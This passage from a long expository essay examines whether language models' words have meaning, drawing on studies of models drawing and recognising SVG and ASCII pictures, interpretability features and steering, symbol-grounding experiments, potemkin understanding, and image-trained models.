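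Vicuna's success shows that the code contains enough information to identify the digit, and that a language model can learn to extract it. But the researchers supplied the connection by labelling the training examples, much as researchers had to train the linear maps that connect vision models with language models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o evidently hadn't formed this connection during their ordinary training.

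Fine-tuning helped much less with the varied pictures in SGP-Bench. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the rendered images of other SVG programs, then trained a small Llama model on 55,000 question-and-answer pairs that linked the code with these descriptions. Its score rose from 46.7% to 51.4%, still below the 57.4% that a larger Llama model scored without the extra training. Recognising ten digits is a narrow enough task to learn from examples, but recognising anything that an SVG file might depict seems to depend on more general abilities.

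### Pictures made of typed characters

ASCII art is made of typed characters, so a face might have slashes for its outline and two @ signs for its eyes. It needs no coordinates, but its vertical arrangement is awkward for a language model. The characters for an ear and the head beneath it can be far apart in the text, because the rest of a line comes between them. To work out that one is directly above the other, the model has to keep track of how far along each line they are.

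Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Latent Canvas*, tested both directions with ASCIIArt-Bench, a benchmark of 200 drawing tasks and 200 recognition tasks. Gemini 3 Pro rated the drawings and marked the recognition answers right or wrong. On a sample of tasks, its scores correlated with people's at 0.85. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 7,000 pieces of ASCII art and called the result SVE-ASCII.

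| Model | Drawing from new requests (0 to 1) | Naming a picture | Choosing its category from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 15% | 20% |
| SVE-ASCII | 0.70 | 20% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 14% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 8% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.51 | 30.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before the extra training | 0.34 | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The models ranked differently at drawing and recognition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew best, scoring 0.72, but named only 15% of the pictures, half as many as Gemini 3.0 Flash, which drew much worse. Skill at one task evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the other. Part of Gemini's lead in recognition may arise because a model from the same family judged the answers and helped to produce the training pictures. Claude's two scores are on different scales, so they don't show that it draws better than it recognises.

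Zheng and colleagues also tested whether learning to draw helps a model recognise ASCII art. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B only to recognise the pictures and another to both recognise and draw them, with the same number of training steps. The copy that learned to draw named 20% of the pictures, compared with 14% for the other. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a 43% relative improvement and as strong evidence that drawing helps a model attend to visual detail.

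With 200 pictures, the difference is 40 correct answers against 28, which could fairly easily arise by chance. The two copies got 21 and 19 right when choosing a category from a list. SVE-ASCII also named 29% of pictures from categories in its training data but only 11% from other categories, so much of what it learned didn't carry over to new ones. Still, the result points towards a connection, because if drawing and recognition relied on entirely separate knowledge, practice at one should do little for the other.

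### How researchers find features

Test scores can't show whether a model uses the same internal state for a word and a drawing. To look for such a state, researchers need a way to pick concepts out of the model's activity, which consists of thousands of numbers for each token. Examining the model's neurons one at a time may not be enough because, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) explains, a neuron often responds to concepts that seem unrelated. A leading explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons.

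A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to untangle this overlap, while leaving the language model unchanged. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives its usual form. If h is the list of numbers in one layer of the model at some token, the autoencoder computes

z = f(Wₑh + bₑ),

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d),

where z is a much longer list than h, the W's and b's are adjustable numbers, and f and g are simple functions. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping nearly all the entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and its column in W_d gives the feature's direction in the model's activity.

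Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). It could reconstruct the activity (1.6, 1.2) by combining the first two directions at strengths 1.6 and 1.2. But the third direction alone, at strength 2, gives the same result, and training favours this solution because it uses fewer features. If that third feature is active mainly in passages about eyes, researchers will call it an "eyes" feature.

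A feature's name is the researchers' interpretation of when the feature is active. They can test it by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. If the output changes as the name suggests, the model probably uses the feature for something like that concept.

### One feature for eyes in prose and code

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, used this method on models made by their employer, Anthropic. They had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG and removed any comments or descriptions that gave away what the drawings were. Then they looked at which features in the middle of another model, Haiku 3.5, were active as it processed the drawings. One feature was active at the eyes in both drawings and also for prose about eyes in several languages.

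The SVG result is striking because a line such as `<circle cx="40" cy="55" r="4"/>` could draw an eye, a spot on a domino or a wheel nut, depending on what surrounds it. If the feature responded to all small circles, it would not be evidence that the model connects this code with eyes.

The researchers therefore varied the surrounding text. An @ sign alone did not activate the feature, but it did after a few characters that suggested the top of a head. In SVG, the small circles activated it only after a larger circle had established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes to the start of the code, the feature no longer activated. The rendered face would still have had eyes, but a model of this kind processes text in order, and nothing before the small circles suggested a face.

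The researchers found similar effects in a more advanced model, Sonnet 4.5, with an SVG drawing of a dog. The model had features for many body parts, and those for eyes, nose and mouth were also active for the ASCII face. When the researchers rearranged the code for the four circles that made up the dog's eyes, the response dropped only for the circle they had moved to the top of the code, before any of the body.

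The model also made mistakes. When the researchers moved the curves that formed the mouth away from the eyes, the "mouth and lips" feature became most active at the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. In another drawing, made by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code and activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after the eyes. These mistakes suggest that the model interprets each shape from the code so far, using clues such as colour, position and order, rather than from anything like the finished picture. This may be partly why the digits are so hard, since an irregular outline offers few clues until it is complete.

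The results also seem at odds with the ASCII benchmark, in which Sonnet 4.5 named only 15% of the pictures. Smiley faces are among the most common kinds of ASCII art, so the model may have features for faces but nothing as useful for a pair of scissors. Or it may have suitable features but not use them reliably when answering questions.

### Turning a face into a cat

A feature that responds to drawings of eyes might not help the model draw them. To test whether features affect drawing, Tarng and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the unlabelled code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew another smiley face, with the smile a little lower.

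They then looked for features that were active in plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats. One was a "say smile" feature, which is active where the word "smile" is likely to come next. When they subtracted it while the model wrote the SVG, the new face had a frown. When they subtracted it at about half that strength, the mouth was a straight line. Subtracting it also produced a frown in ASCII.

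A "say cat" feature, which normally helps the model write the word "cat", had a more elaborate effect. The researchers had found it in plain sentences. When they strengthened it, the model wrote code that added ears, whiskers and a muzzle to the face, though the prompt hadn't mentioned a cat. The new code kept the bold colours and circular shapes of the example.

This is more direct evidence of a connection than a model's ability to draw on request. When a user asks for a cat, the word in the prompt could affect the code by many routes through the model. Here the researchers changed one direction in the model's activity, and the drawing changed to match the word.

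The connection might still depend on the model writing the word. Strengthening "say cat" makes the model more likely to write "cat", and programmers often label the parts of a drawing with comments. If the model wrote a comment containing "cat" before drawing the ears, that comment would act like a request, and the word and the drawing would be linked in the same way as when a user asks for a cat.

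Tarng and colleagues published the work as an informal update, and their team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They give examples but no success rates, so it is unclear how many features behave this way. They studied mostly concrete things and leave open whether similar features exist for artistic style or other abstract qualities.

They also found that features for saying a word worked better for steering than features that respond to the thing. A feature that responds to a smile may therefore not be able to produce one. If recognising and drawing rely on partly different features, that could help explain why Claude and Gemini ranked so differently on the two halves of the ASCII benchmark.

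The researchers also don't know how the model gets from coordinates to "eyes", or from "cat" to coordinates, or whether it forms anything like a picture before it draws. Sonnet 4.5 accepts images as well as text, so training on images may have contributed to its shared features. The study can't show that text alone would produce them.

### From a scene to a word

Large commercial models are hard to study because outsiders don't know exactly what they were trained on. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to watch a connection develop between two kinds of token.

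Their main data were transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about the scene, such as a child taking a book from its mother. The researchers gave every word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To the model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as any two words, and it could learn that they go together only from how people used them.

The test asks whether a note helps the model to predict the matching spoken word. For example, a note might state that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers compared the probability of the spoken "book" after this note with its probability after a note that mentions a toy instead. For a word v, they averaged

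log [ P(v in speech | v in the note) / P(v in speech | another noun in the note) ]

over ten contexts and 99 other nouns. If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.02 after the matching note and 0.005 after the other one, the result is log 4, or about 1.4. A model that had learned no connection would score about zero.

The score rose steadily during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Early on, it was higher for words whose two tokens often occurred near each other in the training data. Later, this relationship weakened while the score kept rising, so Wu and colleagues argue that the models had learned more than which tokens tend to occur together.

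The researchers then traced how the information travels. A transformer contains many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a 12-layer model, they found a few heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, that carried information from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken word. They call these aggregate heads.

To check that the aggregate heads cause the effect, the researchers switched them off. The model's average surprisal for the correct word, −log P, rose from 4.77 to 5.62, which makes the word roughly half as likely. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer left surprisal almost unchanged, at 4.76. Switching off other heads in earlier layers, which collect information at the noun in the note, did not worsen the model's predictions. This is good evidence that the aggregate heads are largely responsible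 for connecting the note with the word.

LSTMs, an older type of network, hardly learned the connection. A one-directional LSTM processes text in order and compresses it into a running summary, so it can't look back at the noun in the note when it predicts a word. Wu and colleagues think this is why it failed. But Mamba-2, a newer design, did learn the connection even though it also keeps a running summary. The type of network seems to matter as well as the data, so an argument about grounding that considers only the training data may be incomplete.

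### Is a token for a scene enough?

Wu and colleagues call this connection symbol grounding, in Harnad's sense. The name seems too generous for the transcripts. Somebody watched the child, recognised the book and typed a word for it. The model received that word as a token, which was as arbitrary as the spoken word it had to predict. Harnad's learner had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The model had something more like a dictionary that translates between two unknown languages, which presents much the same difficulty. A learner might work out which entries correspond and still not know what any of them means. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can also be seen as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols connect with one another.

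They repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A vision network trained only on images turned each part of a photograph into a list of numbers, and the language model received these in place of the notes. For comparison, they used an image generator to replace the relevant object. The models again predicted the word better when the object was present, though the effect was smaller. Switching off the aggregate heads hurt their predictions more than switching off random ones.

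This version is closer to what Harnad had in mind, because a photograph of a book depends on how the book looks, while the token in the notes depends on somebody's decision to call it a book. It also resembles his proposal that a network should learn which patterns go with a name. But he required a system to be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, and predicting a word from a photograph is only a small part of that.

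SVG falls between the notes and the photographs. The digits in a coordinate are arbitrary marks, like the letters of a word, but the relations among the coordinates match the layout of the thing depicted. Code for a cat's head has to place the ears above the eyes and on either side of the middle. A feature that is active for both "eyes" and the circles that depict them therefore connects a word with something that partly preserves how a face looks, unlike a feature that connects two arbitrary tokens.

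### Cats and unicorns

For the few concepts that Tarng and colleagues examined, the same feature is active for both the word and the code that draws the thing, and changing that feature changes what the model draws. This largely establishes that the model, and not just the viewer, connects the two, which a finished drawing alone cannot show. It is cross-modal coreference in a modest sense, because the model treats the word and the code as belonging to the same concept. It goes further than matching the representation spaces of two separate networks, because the model itself uses the connection.

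But the connection is between two kinds of text. Tarng and colleagues also report turning faces into unicorns by steering the model, so it must have some internal state that connects unicorns in prose with the code for drawing one, even though there are no unicorns for that state to be about. If a shared feature were enough to link a word with things in the world, "unicorn" would have such a link too.

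These experiments don't distinguish the two cases. The "say cat" feature would add the same ears and whiskers if cats were mythical, like unicorns, as long as people had written about them and drawn them in the same way. The difference is that real cats are among the causes of what people write and draw. An externalist can use this to argue that the feature is about cats. Harnad would reply that the model has never had to tell a cat from anything else. Steering can't settle the disagreement, because both sides can agree on everything the feature does inside the model.

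## Does a failure to draw a thing show that the word for it lacks meaning?

When someone talks fluently about cats but draws one as a shapeless lump, we may wonder how much they really know about cats. ChatGPT's drawings of January 2023 invite the same suspicion about its words. As an argument, it runs:

1. If "cat" means something to a system, the system can carry what it knows about cats into other formats, such as a drawing.
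2. The model can describe a cat but cannot draw one.
3. So "cat" means nothing to the model.

The second premise was roughly true of ChatGPT at the time but is false of today's leading models. Some recent models still draw bicycles that could not work, though, so anyone who accepts the argument could make it again about the word "bicycle". Whether the argument succeeds depends on the first premise.

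### Why a few answers are enough for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) defend something close to that premise in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They begin by arguing that an exam can't test a student on every possible haiku, but a few questions are usually enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways.

To make this precise, let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haiku. An interpretation f gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Call the correct interpretation f\* and the set of interpretations that people can have F_h. A "keystone" is a minimal set of strings S such that

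if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Suppose that people only ever understand "haiku" in one of three ways: as three lines of five, seven and five syllables (the correct meaning), as three lines of five, eight and five, or as any three-line poem. A poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables fits both wrong interpretations, so anyone who says it isn't a haiku must have the right one, which makes this single poem a keystone. But a language model might have an interpretation that no person has, such as any three-line poem whose middle line has an odd number of syllables. It would also reject the poem, and so pass the test without knowing what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

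If they are right, a model's excellent description of a cat is weaker evidence than the same description from a person. But that doesn't mean a bad drawing proves the model lacks the concept. The definition is also too strict about mistakes, since a single wrong answer makes f different from f\*, and a poet who miscounts a syllable once would therefore not understand haiku.

### How often models fail to apply what they can define

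In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it was then given a short poem to complete, it supplied "soft" for the third line, which had to rhyme with "out". Asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

To find out how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The table shows how often they failed with concepts they had defined correctly:

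| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The researchers doubled the figures for classifying before publishing them, so that guessing would score 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, reverses this but also halves the other two columns, which the researchers had not doubled.

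The post's better point is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test a human comparison group. They rely on mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme is a convincing example, but some other tasks are more open to dispute. For the psychological biases, models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists' opinions served as the correct answers.

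The researchers also measured incoherence, which is closer to the case of a model that can't recognise its own drawing of a cat. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, the figure was about 2%. But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the production tasks.

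In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered them, making some answers slightly wrong on purpose. When the models graded these answers, about 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because it misses any mistake a model makes in both answering and grading. But it also counts every slip it detects as a misunderstanding, including a failure to write a wrong answer on purpose.

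### Do explaining and doing use different parts of a model?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, proposes a reason for such gaps. Training text includes both explanations of multiplication and lines such as "23 × 17 = 391". A network learns to continue each kind of text, but nothing in the training objective makes it use the explanation when it multiplies. Zhang reports that Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9, although it could explain how to compare decimals and even used these two numbers correctly as an example.

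Zhang looked for evidence inside a model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, by writing 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: instructions, an equation, and a sentence that included the result. The vectors for the instructions formed a cluster well away from those for the other two forms. However, instructions also use different words and are a different kind of text, much as a recipe differs from a menu entry for the same cake. These differences might explain the separation, so it doesn't show that the model can't follow the instructions.

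Zhang also argues that networks of this type contain no general mechanism for arithmetic, only stored patterns. Later work by Feucht and colleagues counts against this. They found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers and to work out which month comes six months after August (described in Queloz and Beckmann, 2026, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*).

Zhang's narrower claim, that explaining and doing can use different processes, has better support. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total, about 92, with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A model's description of a cat might likewise rely on knowledge that contributes little to the coordinates it writes to draw one. This would explain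 a bad drawing without showing that the description lacked meaning.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the output

In a person, abilities such as explaining a task, doing it and spotting mistakes in it tend to go together, so failure at one is a fair reason to doubt the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this reasoning is unsafe for language models, whose outputs come from many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel. A model may contain a mechanism that would give the right answer and still fail because that mechanism stays inactive, works from wrong information about the case, is outweighed by worse mechanisms, or lacks the computing steps it needs.

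One example is a network that learned to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis from lists of directions. It sometimes made physically impossible moves, such as jumping over streets, and Keyon Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in the network's internal activity. On trips much longer than those in training, or with many forced detours, the network recorded its own position too weakly, and noise could make it act as if it were at another intersection. Someone who saw only the list of turns would have thought the map was wrong.

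In another case, a model failed to match opening and closing brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

Queloz and Beckmann think that GPT-4o's failed rhyme could have a similar cause, since the model could explain the scheme and tell that the words didn't rhyme. Their examples show that a failure can hide knowledge, but they acknowledge that a model's answers alone can't show whether this one does. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out. They also use "understanding" for mechanisms that make an output trustworthy. A network can understand in this sense by having an accurate map, but that leaves open what makes the map about Manhattan.

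### Models that produce better than they recognise

The first premise should also work in reverse, so a system that can produce something should be able to recognise it. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, found that this often failed. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at producing an answer but worse at choosing the right one from a list. GPT-4 always picked the correct summary of an article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. West and colleagues concluded that models can learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding that people need to produce it.

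Their evidence about pictures is weaker because Midjourney made the pictures and other networks, such as CLIP, had to recognise them. The failures therefore don't show that any single system could draw what it couldn't recognise.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes this paradox as the opposite of the usual gap, in which models check answers better than they produce them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the usual gap in newer models that answered without reasoning first. They were good at judging whether an item belonged to a set, but worse at listing the acceptable items. On one kind of set, the difference on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.8. The gap closed when models reasoned first, where they could work through a rule. A missing concept is a poor explanation for such a gap, because reasoning gives the model no new information about the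 concept.

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. Later studies using different tests suggest that the best models have become much better at applying definitions. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) used 1,244 questions that give a familiar term a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so they must have been applying the new definition when they had it. This test is easier than the potemkin tasks, though, because the prompt contains the definition.

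Smaller models can still describe a strategy far more often than they carry it out. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a study of competition between sellers who choose where to locate, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30% of the time in most conditions but carried it out only once in 135 attempts. In one condition, GPT-5-mini did both equally often, at 25.9%, but it seems to have sometimes done each without the other.

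### People who can't draw a bicycle

People also fail to carry familiar concepts into other formats. In *The science of cycology*, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson (2006) tested what people know about the basic design of a bicycle. They made frequent and serious mistakes, such as believing that the chain goes around both wheels. Cycling experts and people who had a real bicycle in front of them made fewer mistakes, but both groups still made some. In an account quoted on the blog Isegoria, Lawson says that she tested more than 200 students and parents, of whom over 96% had learned to cycle as children and 52% owned a bicycle. The designer Gianluca Gimini collected drawings of bicycles that people made from memory, and according to Hyperallergic, some of these also show a chain attached to the front wheel.

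On her web page about the research, Lawson cites psychologist Kevin O'Regan's suggestion that people may use the world as an "outside memory". They have little need to remember where the chain goes if they can look. A text-trained model has no bicycle to look at, so its mistakes need a different explanation. But people who draw a bicycle incorrectly still know what "bicycle" means, so meaning can't require the ability to draw a detailed bicycle that would work.

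A defender of the first premise could require only a recognisable drawing, which most of these people could probably produce. People blind from birth are a harder case for the premise. They use "red" competently and know a lot about colour, but they can't pick out a red object by sight or check the colour of a drawing. If Harnad is right that their other experience gives these words meaning, then to show that a model's words lack meaning, one would have to show that the model has no such connections to the world, which a bad drawing can't establish.

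A bad drawing shows different things under different theories of meaning. On Kripke's account, a student can refer to Peano while being wrong about him, so being wrong about a cat's ears doesn't stop "cat" from referring to cats. According to conceptual role theory, a model that doesn't know where the ears go lacks part of the concept but may have the rest. Harnad requires a system to be able to identify the things its words refer to, so failing to recognise cats would count against a system more directly than failing to draw them.

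### Other reasons why a drawing can fail

Sometimes the model that writes the description doesn't make the picture. In September 2025, the linguist Mark Liberman asked GPT-5 to draw a cat with four labelled body parts. He reports in the Language Log post *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) that the picture was good but the labels were absurdly misplaced. The post also shows a picture of a possum, made for the economist Gary Smith, in which the nose label pointed to a leg and the tail label to a foot. When Liberman uploaded an existing picture, GPT-5 labelled it much better, though a reader pointed out that one label marked an empty spot.

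Another reader suggested that the language model passes the request to a separate image generator and receives a finished picture. If so, the model might correctly represent where a cat's nose belongs but lack information about where the generator put it. That arrangement can't explain a bad drawing in SVG, because the same model writes the shapes and the labels. If it has placed the tip of an ear at (27, 18), it can label the ear by ending a line at those coordinates.

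Even when a model writes the drawing code itself, a bad picture can have several causes, and each predicts something different:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has no usable concept of a cat | It also gets questions about cats' bodies wrong and can't recognise a cat from code |
| It is bad with coordinates | It makes similar mistakes with plain arrangements of squares and circles |
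| It can't see the result | It corrects its mistakes after seeing the picture |
| It has too little room to reason | It draws better when it can work out positions first |

More than one of these explanations may apply. A model that improves after seeing its own bad drawing must already have some idea of what a cat looks like, because the bad drawing doesn't show what a good one would look like. GPT-3.5 had even less help in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, yet its drawings improved over repeated attempts. So a complete lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the ChatGPT drawings of the same period, although nobody tested the cat drawing in this way.

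### What a good drawing shows

A model's successes need the same scrutiny as its failures. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably sorted film reviews into positive and negative. It relied partly on actors' names, which happened to correlate with good or bad reviews in its data. When researchers replaced a name with one associated with the opposite verdict, the model often changed its answer.

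A good drawing of a cat could similarly depend on a familiar arrangement of a circle and two triangles. The web contains many cat icons in SVG, and a model that has learned a common layout can vary its colours and proportions without knowing much else about cats. A model is less likely to have learned a layout for an unusual request, such as a pelican on a bicycle, but it could still join a familiar pelican to a familiar bicycle.

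A drawing can still be evidence if the model has practised on SVG files, since people also learn to draw by practising. But people usually made those files while looking at a picture, so the model may have learned where a cat's ears go from the code rather than from prose descriptions. A test of what a model can learn about appearance from ordinary writing therefore needs a model trained without such files. The model must also have been trained without images, which rules out most leading models of 2026.

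### A test that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would use a fully documented training corpus that the developers can confirm contains only text and code. The corpus would have to exclude the output of models trained on images, and no such model could supply rewards during training. The developers would train one copy of a model on the whole corpus and a second copy on the same corpus without any code that draws recognisable things, though code for charts and abstract shapes could stay. If both copies drew equally well, the removed code could not be the reason they can draw.

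The test would then use objects that nobody has drawn before. For example:

*A tovel is an animal with a square head. Its ears hang from the bottom edge of its head and its tail grows from the top edge. One of its eyes is twice as wide as the other.*

Each model would do three tasks for every such object. It would answer questions that the definition doesn't answer directly, such as whether a tovel that lowers its head into a pond would wet its ears or its tail first. It would draw the tovel in SVG. It would also pick out the tovel from four unlabelled SVG programs written by people, three of which have one detail changed, such as putting the ears on top. The order of the shapes in the code should vary, because Tarng and colleagues found that it affects which parts a model recognises.

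A computer could check the drawings exactly. If the head is `<rect x="30" y="20" width="40" height="40"/>`, its top edge is at y = 20 and its bottom edge at y = 60, so the tail must meet the top edge and the ears the bottom edge. This avoids relying on CLIP, whose scores barely change when a spatial relation is reversed. The models shouldn't grade their own drawings either. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which used invented laws of physics, leading models failed to detect their own mistakes in 5 of 6, 7 of 9 and 10 of 15 failed trials.

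As a control, the models would also draw the same layout from plain instructions, such as a square with two triangles touching its bottom edge. A model that fails this control has trouble with coordinates, regardless of what it has learned about tovels. If it passes but draws the tovel's ears on top of its head, it has failed to apply the definition when drawing.

*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) is a precedent for testing the same items in several formats. It used questions, paraphrases and generated images to test models on sentences that readers tend to misinterpret at first, like "While the cat washed the kitten slept". Using the same items matters because overall scores don't show whether a model succeeds on the same ones in each format. Suppose a model draws 60 of 100 objects correctly and recognises 60. If the two abilities were unrelated, it would succeed at both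 for about 36 objects. If it succeeded at both for nearly 60, the abilities would probably depend on the same knowledge, unless some objects were harder in every format, which the control drawings would help to reveal. Researchers should also report the scores and not just the difference between them. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which compares identifying what someone thinks with predicting what they will do, points out that two equal scores can both be bad.

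People should take the test too, both with and without seeing their drawing as they make it. If they often misplaced the tail when they could specify only coordinates, the same mistake by a model would be weak evidence about its concepts.

The test could show whether a model can draw and recognise something it has met only in words. If the model did well at the questions and the control drawings but could not draw or recognise tovels, that would be much better evidence of a missing connection than the cat of January 2023. But even a perfect score would not show that "ear" refers to ears, because the definition of a tovel builds a new concept out of old words. Harnad's definition of a zebra does the same, but his learner had already seen horses and stripes.

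## Would images, a body or feeling give a model's words meaning?

A model trained only on text has never seen the things its words describe, so an obvious remedy is to show it pictures. Engineers have gone further and connected some language models to robots. Some philosophers think that even a robot would lack something, because it might feel nothing.

### How a model links pictures with words

CLIP, the network that Sharma and colleagues used to score drawings, turns pictures and captions into vectors in the same space. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how it learns to do this. During training, it receives a batch of pictures with their captions, and the training procedure pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. For picture i, training lowers

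−log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)],

where sᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity between picture i and caption j, and the sum covers every caption in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption.

Suppose a batch has only two pairs, and the photograph of a cat scores 2 with "a cat" and 1 with "a car". The network gives the right caption a probability of 0.73, for a loss of about 0.31. If training changes the scores to 4 and 0, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to about 0.02.

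Many chatbots instead use a vision network, which divides a picture into patches and produces vectors for them. A small network called a projector then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the picture's vectors and then the user's question as one sequence. Each picture took up 576 places in this sequence in the experiments in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

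### Do image-trained models pick up what a sentence implies?

After reading "He hammered the nail into the wall", people recognise a picture of a nail faster when the nail is horizontal, although the sentence doesn't mention its position. Many psychologists take this as evidence that people understand sentences partly by simulating what they would see or hear. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, adapted the task for models. Their main model was ImageBind, which builds on a version of CLIP and also processes sound. They tested whether its vector for a sentence was closer to its vector for a picture or sound that matched what the sentence implied than to its vector for one that didn't.

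To find out why the model failed with some features, they also wrote explicit labels, such as "The nail was horizontal", and compared these with the pictures and with the original sentences. The table shows where they found a significant effect:

| Implied feature | Sentence with picture or sound | Label with picture or sound | Sentence with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes | Yes | No |
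| Orientation | No | Yes | No |
| Apparent size | No | No | No |
| Volume | No | No | No |

ImageBind could therefore match "horizontal" with a picture of a horizontal nail, but did not connect "horizontal" with hammering a nail into a wall. The colour test may have found no effect only because it was small, with 12 sets of items. Even the significant effects were small, with similarities differing by about 0.01.

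Jones and colleagues found no significant effect when they compared the sentence and label vectors of GPT-2, which learned only from text. They consider this consistent with the view that training on images is crucial. But the difference between GPT-2 and ImageBind on this test was not significant (p = 0.20), and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of what later text-trained models can infer.

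In the human data, a mismatched picture or sound slowed people's answers by about 47 milliseconds. ImageBind's similarities helped predict response times for shape but could not account for the whole delay. ViLT, a model that processes words and picture patches together throughout, predicted the times for shape better than a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred times as many captioned pictures. BridgeTower, which also lets words and pictures influence each other during processing, did worse than CLIP, so these results are mixed evidence that people combine language and vision closely.

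### Comparing models of equal accuracy

A model trained on images may behave differently simply because it is a better model, which was a problem for the word-rating comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mickus, Zosa and Paperno tried to avoid this problem in *Grounded and Well-rounded* (2023). They trained hundreds of small models to write English captions for video clips from the video, a Chinese caption, another English caption, or a combination of these. They then selected groups of models with nearly equal accuracy and measured how often two models predicted the same next word.

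Models trained on only one kind of input agreed much more with models trained on the same kind. In about 88% of comparisons, a random pair with the same training agreed more often than a random pair with different training. This is unsurprising, since a video and a caption contain different information.

The more informative comparison tested all the models on English captions alone, whether they had trained only on those captions or on other inputs as well. The figure was then 52%, where 50% would mean no difference. Mickus and colleagues take this as evidence of "strong" grounding, in which other inputs change how a model processes language rather than just giving it more information. The effect is tiny, though, and some of these models had Chinese as their extra input rather than video. The result also shows only that the models behave differently, which could happen without any change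 in whether their words mean something. The researchers acknowledge that much larger models might give different results.

### Using a category word for pictures without being taught to

Harnad's zebra example suggests another way to test what images add. Once a learner can connect some words with things it sees, its knowledge from language should let it apply other words to what it sees. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested this with a language model and a vision network that had never processed text. They left both unchanged and trained only a projector between them.

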